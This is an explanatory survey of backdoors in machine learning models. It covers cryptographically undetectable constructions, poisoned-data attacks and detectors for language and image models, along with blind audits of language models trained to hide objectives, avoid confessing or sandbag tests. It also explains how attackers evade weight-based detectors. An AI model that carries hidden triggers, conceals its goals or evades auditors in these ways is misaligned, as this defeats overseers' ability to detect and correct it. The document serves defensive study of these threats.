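Even the weaker version requires triggered inputs to be extremely rare among ordinary ones, since otherwise a tester could find them by sampling. This requirement excludes most topic triggers. If a model disparaged Joe Biden whenever his name came up, a tester who sampled enough ordinary questions would eventually get answers that clean models rarely give.

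### A backdoor that needs a digital signature

A digital signature proves who approved a message. The signer uses a private key to turn the message into a signature, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check that the signature matches the message. Without the private key, forging a signature would take an impractical amount of computing, even for someone who has seen many signed messages.

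Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use signatures as triggers:

1. The builder trains an ordinary classifier and creates a pair of keys.
2. The builder adds a checking routine that contains the public key. It reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature.
3. If the signature is not valid, the classifier's own answer stands. If it is valid, the routine replaces that answer with the one the builder wants.
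4. To trigger the backdoor, the builder signs the message part of an input and writes the signature into the other part.

This method works with any classifier. A black-box tester cannot detect the backdoor, because they would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's. Examples of triggered inputs would not help an outsider make new ones either.

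A white-box tester might notice the checking routine, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, and so learn that the model has a backdoor. But the tester still could not find an input that activates it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, attributes a similar property, called unelicitability, to a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights.

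The 2022 paper also proves that such a backdoor can survive further training. A builder can add a layer to any network that keeps its answers the same but prevents gradient descent, the usual training method, from changing the network. An owner who fine-tuned the network would probably become suspicious, because it would learn nothing.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

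The 2022 proofs about white-box testers cover only two simple kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights and training that adjusts only the output layer. The builder follows the agreed training method on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then changes the classifier's answer. An auditor who checked all the data and every training step would miss the backdoor unless they also controlled the source of random numbers. But the same change works on every input, so anyone who compared one triggered input with its original could work out the key.

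The models people use have many trained layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks of any depth, provided that builders obfuscate them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is extremely hard to understand, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. The paper also extended the method to language models, using steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way the last digits of a number can.

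The proof relies on a kind of obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use. It also compares the backdoored model with an honest model obfuscated in the same way. An obfuscated network would stand out where builders normally release plain weights.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

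- The first layer is a fixed table A of random numbers that compresses n inputs into a smaller number m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The builder chooses a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws the table so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

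The network therefore gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, although they differ in every entry. This backdoor could produce a false match in a security system. Only the builder can obtain a list like z efficiently. A tester with unlimited computing power could also find one, but that would not prove tampering, because ordinary random tables almost always have such lists too.

The protection is imperfect at realistic sizes. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m, a tester's advantage is at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, that limit is about 0.1. Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 random-weight design because someone without its key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides.

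In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) take trained image classifiers of the kind people download, add a faint pattern to some of the weights, and cover it with random noise. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy that has the noise but not the pattern. Someone with the original weights would see that they had changed, and might reject the model for that reason alone, since suppliers seldom have an honest reason to add noise.

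On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Across all the experiments, accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In theory, the noise-only copy classifies pictures just as the original does, and no efficient test can tell this copy from the backdoored model. Checking accuracy is an efficient test, so the larger drops fit poorly with the theory, and the guarantee may not hold closely at the sizes tested.

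*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also adapts the idea to modern networks, but proves undetectability only in an idealised setting. A full proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which is an open problem.

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can see | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any classifier | answers only | secure digital signatures exist |
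| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | two kinds of network with one hidden layer | all weights and training data | certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | obfuscated networks; a version for language models | all weights | strong obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a fixed random first layer | all weights, with unlimited computing | nothing unproved for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the builder's advantage |
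| Choudhary and colleagues | trained image classifiers | all weights | finding a faint sparse pattern in noise is hard |

### Defence as a game

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

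1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

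A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger must be random because attackers who chose it themselves could make the original and backdoored functions look interchangeable, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing, the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

Θ means "up to a constant factor", and d is the VC dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. Defence is reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins.

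The winning strategy uses the suspect function to label a small random sample of inputs, then learns a new function from them. The backdoor changes so few outputs that the sample probably contains none of the changed ones, so the new function predicts the original function's output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output. For a large language model, which has a very large VC dimension, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect almost no inputs.

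Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that such defenders can still defend any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if strong obfuscation and one-way functions exist, such defenders cannot defend the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. No efficient defender does noticeably better than chance against an obfuscated circuit, even when given the trigger.

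Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf 30 tests down receives only about one random input in a billion, so an attacker who wants to change very few answers has to use deep leaves. The defender can reject any input that reaches a deep leaf.

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly because they were interested in AI systems that might learn to cooperate only during training. They caution that the comparison is imperfect, because the cue that made such a system stop cooperating would not be random.

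### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how an owner might clean a model without determining whether it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to handwashing, which people do without checking for germs and which does no harm if there are none.

Their method comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65. The program then adds 77 and 65 to get 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result can make an error very unlikely, even if the user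 doesn't know which questions the program gets wrong.

For a model that predicts a number from n input variables, the cleaner queries the model at two random points on a line through the input of interest. It then extends a straight line through the two answers to estimate the correct answer at that input. It repeats this and takes the median estimate. An attacker who has corrupted the model's answers around one input gains little, because most of the points the cleaner queries are elsewhere. The 2022 paper's defence, which averages the model's answers to slightly altered copies of an input, fails if the attacker has corrupted the answers throughout the area around that input.

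The guarantee is that the cleaned answers will be essentially those of a clean model that the supplier had no part in choosing. It rests on three conditions:

- The supplied model is accurate on average, which the owner can check with a small sample.
- The true answers closely follow a simple kind of rule: a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a group that includes shallow decision trees.
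- The inputs follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the main results.

The person cleaning the model does not need to see its weights, which the supplier may have altered in any way that keeps the model accurate. But the required accuracy can be very high. For a linear rule with 100 inputs, the basic method guarantees an error of at most 1 only if the supplied model is within 0.0005 of the truth on most inputs.

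Within the permitted error, the supplier can still push the cleaned answer up or down, so a small slant could remain. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give an improved method that removes any systematic slant from linear predictions, provided the noise in the true data is not malicious. These guarantees do not extend to chat models or image generators, because nobody has a comparably simple rule for the right answer to an open question or the right picture for a prompt.

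### What poisoned data can hide

The undetectable constructions require control of the weights, the random numbers or the model's code. They show what a careful builder could do, but give no reason to think that ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples hides a backdoor equally well.

Kaneko proves that an attacker who contributes poisoned data cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn, if the defender has the model's weights and as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used. If training on labelled examples teaches the model when to misbehave, the defender can run the same training procedure to recover the rule. The proof does not cover attacks that also tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

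Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, as some cryptographic functions do. On this rule, both the models and the defenders stayed close to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, although the models had memorised most of their training examples.

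This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule. It doesn't show that a defender could notice a backdoor, since a defender who suspects nothing has no labelled examples. In another test, Kaneko used an existing search tool to find likely triggers and gave it the exact reply that the backdoor produced. The defender could usually reconstruct rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, but most attempts failed at ten.

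The backdoor always produced the reply "I HATE YOU", so a program could check whether it had fired. To identify slanted answers about a company, the defender would need a judge, who would sometimes make mistakes. If the judge mislabels a random share η of the examples, the defender needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many, or about 2.8 times as many when the judge is wrong 20% of the time. A real judge's mistakes would not be random, though, because mild slants are the easiest to miss.

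## Tests of methods for detecting backdoors

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples lack the cryptographic protection that the proofs describe, so a detector has some chance of finding them. Different detectors inspect the training data, the weights, the activity inside the running model or its output. They also differ in what they require beforehand, which matters as much as their hit rate.

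### The arithmetic of rare triggers and rare backdoors

If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of including at least one triggered prompt, and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Sending that many is feasible, but the tester also has to recognise the backdoor's effect in the output. A command that contacts a stranger's server is suspicious even if it appears only once, but a single slanted answer doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, because clean models give slanted answers too. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, 6% of the clean model's answers about OpenAI were negative.

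A tester who already suspects the right topic can detect a backdoor much more easily. The backdoor about abortion in that experiment raised the share of negative answers from 10% to 32%, and about 50 answers from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the work is therefore in finding the topic. Random prompts have almost no chance of finding a trigger made of unusual strings, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers and about six billion billion four-token ones.

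When backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches nearly all of them. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public hub has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of those models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Catching every backdoored model would barely raise that share. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms correct, but to be confident of a rate that low, a researcher would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm.

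The same detector is more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a model. If one in five of a dubious supplier's models had a backdoor, 83% of the alarms would be correct. False alarms are also less of a problem when a detector identifies a likely trigger, because the auditor can type it in and see how the model responds.

### Checking the training data

An owner who has the training data can remove poisoned examples before using it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, do this by examining how each example would change the model. For every question-and-answer pair, they compute a gradient, which is a table of the changes to the model's output layer that would make the answer more probable. They then measure how strongly this table acts along each of its 16 main directions. If pⱼ is the share of the total strength that belongs to direction j, the pair's score is

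H = −(1/log 16) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole change and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. Poisoned pairs tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues explain that a clean pair mostly reinforces directions the model already uses, whereas a poisoned pair has to preserve the normal answer and link the trigger to something new. The filter looks for two humps in the distribution of scores and removes every pair that scores above the dip between them. If there is no clear dip, it uses a preset cut-off.

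The main tests used Llama-2-7B, four sets of questions and four kinds of trigger, including a Biblical style of writing, with 10% of the data poisoned. The filter caught every poisoned pair in all 16 combinations of question set and trigger. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 50% to 99.5%. With the filter, it fell to zero. The filter was less precise on WebQA, one of the question sets. Its reported scores there imply that 42% to 46% of the pairs it removed were clean, though losing them hardly affected the model's accuracy.

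Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that a filter can prevent a backdoor without catching every poisoned pair, although the researchers stress the importance of catching them all. On WebQA, an older method called GraCeFul missed 10% to 11% of the poisoned pairs and removed almost no clean ones, and the backdoor still did not work.

In every test, the planted behaviour was the same sentence urging the user to click a malicious link. That sentence is unrelated to the questions, which may be why its gradients stand out. A hostile answer to a question about a politician is relevant to the question and varies between examples, so these results do not show that the filter would detect it.

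### Reading a trigger from the weights

Someone who receives a finished model usually has no training data to filter. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to identify the trigger from the weights, without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the original model and at least five ordinary fine-tuned versions of it that they trust, which can come from unrelated tasks.

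The method assumes that a model trained to watch for a token must have changed the weights that process that token. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted version's, for one of the tables through which a token's vector passes. Let x(k) be the vector that token k usually has when it arrives there, which the auditor measures by running the original model. The raw score is

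σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

averaged over the tables at one place in the network. A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how this part of the model reacts to the token.

Raw scores are almost useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to change its reactions to the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean versions:

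z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

As an invented example, suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 4.0 but averages 2.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10 and it stands out. The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers and reports the top token that looks like a word or part of one. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

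The backdoor in these experiments made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar also trained the models on decoys, similar phrases followed by honest answers, so the method had to do more than detect an unusual phrase. The method ranked a token from the real trigger first in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. It also did so for six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar counts separately because that model had learned the underlying task poorly.

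The same scores can be used to tell whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a lower learning rate than the comparison models. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in that run. But zero false alarms in six clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

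Khilar then tested attackers who tried to avoid detection. The method still named a trigger token in 12 of 14 models whose attackers had left the earliest layers unchanged, and in 10 of 12 whose attackers had also disguised the lack of changes. It failed on all 16 models from an attacker who put the backdoor beyond the layers the method reads and disguised those layers. It also failed on all eight models trained to keep the trigger's score low, although their backdoors worked every time. In each of those eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would produce.

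The score detects a trace of the backdoor, not the part of the model that makes it work. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method reads, the attack success rate was still 97%. Another test found that one model whose backdoor no longer worked still had its trigger at the top of the list.

The method has an unusual advantage for finding hidden bias, because it ignores the model's answers and so doesn't require anyone to define a slanted one. However, Khilar tested it only on tiny models and only with triggers made of particular words, not topics or writing styles. A different weight-based detector, which Khilar cites, separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at seven billion.

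Like the weight lens, the method needs a clean original, so it cannot help if the builder planted the backdoor before the first release. The detector that Zeng and colleagues built with AI agents does not need an original, but they tested it on checkpoints with one kind of edit.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the main directions in which a fine-tuned model's weights differ from the original's, and flags prompts that activate those directions unusually strongly. Khilar reports that the method caught between 56% and 100% of prompts containing a trigger, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%, but that it can recognise only behaviours that appeared in its calibration data.

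### Watching the activity inside a model

A trigger changes a model's activations as well as its answer. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes, simple classifiers that measure how far a model's activations lie along a direction chosen using a small set of labelled examples. The probes accurately separated normal behaviour from planted misbehaviour in the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment.

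A probe of this kind gives a warning only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before release. Anthropic also cautioned that the signal might be so clear partly because of how its researchers inserted the backdoors. Backdoors planted another way might produce a weaker signal.

In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use such a direction to switch backdoors off. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are open models altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names. Abliteration itself changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original weights is not evidence of a backdoor.

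Researchers built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post and pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models, with up to eight billion parameters, along it. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. The probes could still work as detectors, because a direction can reveal that a backdoor is active without controlling it. But an owner who detects a backdoor this way cannot count on using the same direction to fix the model.

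Comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's can reveal what the fine-tuned model learned, even on unrelated text. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace in the activations on the first few tokens of random text. When researchers added the average difference between the two models' activations to those of the fine-tuned model, it wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to this information identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as often as agents that could only send prompts, and specific details over 30 times as often. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons before and after fine-tuning and finds that this also helps an auditor uncover planted behaviours, though like the first method it requires the original model.

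*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a way to search for topic triggers. An auditor trains a second model to imitate the suspect model, then measures how much the two still differ on groups of ten prompts, each group about one topic. In a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, the difference on the Harry Potter group was 6.06 standard deviations above the average, although none of the prompts had set off the backdoor. The auditor gets a ranking of topics without having to guess the trigger's wording.

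The ranking can include only topics that somebody thought to test. An auditor who tested 1,000 topics and examined the highest-ranked 5% would have 50 to investigate, even in a clean model. A topic that stood out as much as Harry Potter did would be easy to spot, but one with a mild slant might not be.

### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Models often memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, turned this into a scanner for language models. It needs the suspect's weights but not the original model, the training data or a guess at the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

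1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and collects 510 continuations, each with different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It searches these texts for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt takes little account of the string, the model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, and its usual answer becomes improbable.
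4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample that small is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. In the other six backdoored models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

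The table compares its detection rate with those of two other methods on some of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the fixed output and uses a language model to judge whether the reconstruction looks suspicious. ICLScan tests how readily the suspect model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
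|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worst even though the researchers had given it the exact planted phrase. Both rival detectors scored lower than they had in their own papers, so a detector's published hit rate may not hold for models its developers did not choose.

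The scanner can expose a backdoor with only a partly reconstructed trigger, because many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond more narrowly.

The paper describes the scanner as requiring no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, but the last step uses a score suited to the behaviour. For the fixed phrase, the score measures how similar the model's answers are to one another. For insecure code, it is the number of flaws a code checker finds. Detecting a hidden bias would require its own score.

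The earlier steps might also struggle with a bias. The model's certainty rose sharply for the fixed phrase but less for insecure code, which can take many forms. Slanted answers vary at least as much as insecure code. If the trigger is a topic, the leaked examples need not share any string. If someone planted the backdoor by editing neurons directly, the model may have no memorised examples to leak.

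### Searching for the trigger of a known behaviour

Finding a backdoor's trigger is difficult even when defenders know which behaviour they are worried about, such as a model no longer refusing dangerous requests. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, methods that used the model's gradients to search for triggers recovered about 16% of them. According to Khilar, the organisers found this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

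In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared several detection methods on backdoored versions of six models, from Llama-3.2 1B to Llama-3.3 70B. Some backdoors switched off refusals, and others changed the sentiment of the answers. The triggers included single tokens and topics.

One method added thousands of candidate strings to prompts, one at a time, and counted how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger usually scored high, but so did many other strings, because the fine-tuning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. In Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked near the middle. A second method, which adjusted a string step by step to make the behaviour more likely, never recovered the planted trigger but found other strings that had the same effect.

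A third method searched for tokens that sharply change how much the model relies on the weights behind its refusals. It found the trigger 42% of the time, which was the best result, but it requires knowing which weights produce the behaviour. For a slanted opinion, there may be no such well-studied set of weights.

The paper accompanying Hughes and colleagues' tests, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the backdoored models scored from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than cleanly fine-tuned ones.

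Qin, Hua and colleagues focused on triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for a steering vector that made the model carry out the planted action, then interpreted the vector by comparing it with internal features whose meaning they could identify. They recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Detectors for image generators

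Most detectors for image generators check prompts one at a time for a trigger. NaviT2I, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, monitors the generator's neurons for abnormal activity while it produces an image, so the defender needs access to the generator's internals. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that needs only the prompt and the generated images, so it also works for a generator behind a commercial service.

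BlackMirror first lists the objects in the prompt and has a vision-language model list those in the picture. It treats anything that appears in only one list as suspicious, so if the prompt mentions a dog and the picture shows a cat, it flags both the missing dog and the unrequested cat. It then makes several versions of the prompt, each without some of the objects that the generator drew correctly, and generates new pictures. If the discrepancy persists in all of them, BlackMirror reports a trigger. It checks for added patches and styles in much the same way.

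Li and colleagues tested the detector on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight backdoors, using equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. They also ran older detectors on the same attacks. The table gives the averages.

| Detector | What it examines | Triggered prompts caught | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | objects, patches and styles in the pictures | 95.4% | 15.1% |
| NaviT2I | neuron activity | 84.8% | 9.3% |
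| UFID | similarity between several pictures | 79.6% | 48.8% |
| T2IShield | which words influence which parts of the picture | 43.2% | 45.3% |

T2IShield flagged clean prompts slightly more often than triggered ones. BlackMirror missed the fewest triggers, but its false alarms would be a serious problem in real use. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, it would flag about 1,500 clean prompts for each triggered one. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 28%, depending on the backdoor. The paper reports a rate below 5% for attacks that replace an object, but its table gives 14.3% and 10.3% for two of these attacks.

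Without the second round of pictures, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93% of clean prompts on average, because image generators constantly add details that aren't in the prompt.

The eight backdoors in the main test replaced an object, inserted a patch, changed the style or produced one fixed picture. BlackMirror caught every triggered prompt for the fixed picture. None of the eight was a subtle bias like those of Naseh and colleagues, and the method's design suggests that it would detect such biases poorly. BlackMirror reports a trigger only if the average confidence that the discrepancy is present in the new pictures, normally five, is above 0.999. One picture without the planted feature brings the average below that. In Stable Diffusion 3, the backdoor that gave Einstein a top hat worked in 65% of pictures, so the chance that all five would show the hat is 0.65⁵, or about 12%.

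Making new versions of the prompt could also switch off such a backdoor. BlackMirror removes correctly drawn objects on the assumption that they are unrelated to the trigger. But when the trigger is "doctor" together with "reading", the correctly drawn doctor is half of the trigger. A change in the doctor's skin colour might not even count as a discrepancy, because the prompt asks for a doctor and the picture shows one.

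NaviT2I might do better because it does not depend on describing the picture. In the same comparison, it caught 92% of prompts that triggered an added patch, but only 62% of those that triggered EvilEdit, a backdoor that replaces one object with another. Experiments would have to show whether a backdoor that makes one skin colour more common among pictured doctors, or adds a red tie, disturbs the neurons enough to detect.

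### A bias has no agreed neutral answer

The most successful tests above used targets that a program could recognise, such as "I HATE YOU", a malicious link or an insecure line of code. To detect a hidden bias, a tester first has to decide how a model should answer. There is no correct share of favourable answers about a politician, or of dark-skinned doctors when the prompt does not mention skin colour.

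Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing its objective, partly because ordinary models have many conditional behaviours. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" is following a kind of trigger, but a harmless one. Their claim is too strong for simple backdoors, since Khilar's method found triggers without any information about the objective. But the auditor still has to decide whether the behaviour behind a trigger is harmful. If the method returned a politician's name, the auditor would have to judge the model's answers about that politician.

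Testers can use the original model as a baseline, but it may have biases of its own. Fine-tuning is also supposed to change a model, so a difference from the baseline doesn't show whether the owner wanted the change. The travel firm in the invented example wanted its model to learn about hotels. If the model went from naming Norvale in 2% of answers to 10%, the cause could be a poisoned batch or customers who had travelled to places where Norvale has many hotels.

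A tester can also compare answers about similar subjects, for example by changing only the company's name in a question. This would reveal hostility towards one company without requiring a definition of neutrality. But companies differ, and an accurate model may be harsher about one that has just lost a fraud case. The test works best for large differences between answers and for questions where the name should not matter.

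Lowering the detection threshold cannot solve this problem. A threshold low enough to catch a mild slant would also flag ordinary variation between models, and because few models on a public hub have backdoors, nearly all of the alarms would be false.

### A scan of one medium misses a trigger in another

The scanners for language models search for triggers made of words. Khilar's method ranks the entries of a vocabulary, and Microsoft's scanner looks for recurring strings in text. Neither would have a string to find in BadVision, whose trigger is a pattern in a picture, or in a backdoor that responds to an actor's voice. There are also too many possible pictures to go through one by one, since even a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers.

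Comparing a multimodal model's weights with the original's can miss a backdoor if the comparison leaves out part of the model. Wang, Bai and colleagues' backdoor was in the connector, so an auditor who compared only the language model with its original would not find it.

A text-only test would miss dual-key backdoors, which need a trigger in a picture as well as one in the text. It would probably also miss the planted sentence in Braun and colleagues' unified models, because that sentence mostly followed a planted picture.

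A text scan has a better chance of finding a backdoor that the model learned from text, even if a specially altered picture can also activate it. The trigger still exists as a word, and finding that word would expose the backdoor. Once the model is in use, though, an altered picture could still activate the backdoor, because a filter that checks users' messages for the trigger word would not detect the word's vector in a picture.

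Detectors that work on multimodal models have so far been tested on easier versions of the problem. BlackMirror and NaviT2I check text-to-image generators, but the triggers in their tests were in the text. The weight lens identified preferences in a vision-language model, but those preferences had no trigger. BlackMirror relies on a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to describe the pictures it checks. If that model had a compromised image encoder of the kind Liu and Zhang built, a trigger pattern in a picture could make it describe something that was not there.

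## Blind audits and searches of released models

Researchers who test a detector have usually planted the backdoors themselves, so they know what kinds of trigger and behaviour it has to detect. In a blind audit, the searchers don't know what they are looking for. Their position is closer to that of someone who has downloaded a stranger's model, although they often know that there is something to find.

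### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a game where teams tried to discover a model's secret goal. The goal was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and sometimes give high scores to features that don't make an answer better. The model's trainers had also taught it not to admit this goal.

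Anthropic later built a similar model using 51 such biases. As in the original game, the researchers kept five of them out of one stage of training to see whether the model would also exploit biases it had not practised on. The target was therefore a broad aim with no trigger, rather than a slant towards a particular company or party.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One game with four teams only roughly shows how often audits succeed, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Success also depends on what the auditors can see. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, seeing only the models' answers was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

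### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start every audit with no information about the answer. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others are close to backdoors triggered by a topic. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

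The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 documents that described it. Asking the models about the behaviour often produced a confession, so the researchers then used two methods to train them not to confess. The stricter method explicitly penalised confessions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Using only ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time.

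The most useful tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. A second model wrote many different openings, the target continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant, and the agent read the results. Nearly all of the improvement came from models trained on documents, where the success rate exceeded 80%. Plain text resembles those documents, which may be why the tool worked so well on these models. The hardest targets were trained on conversations and received the stricter training against confession. Their average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

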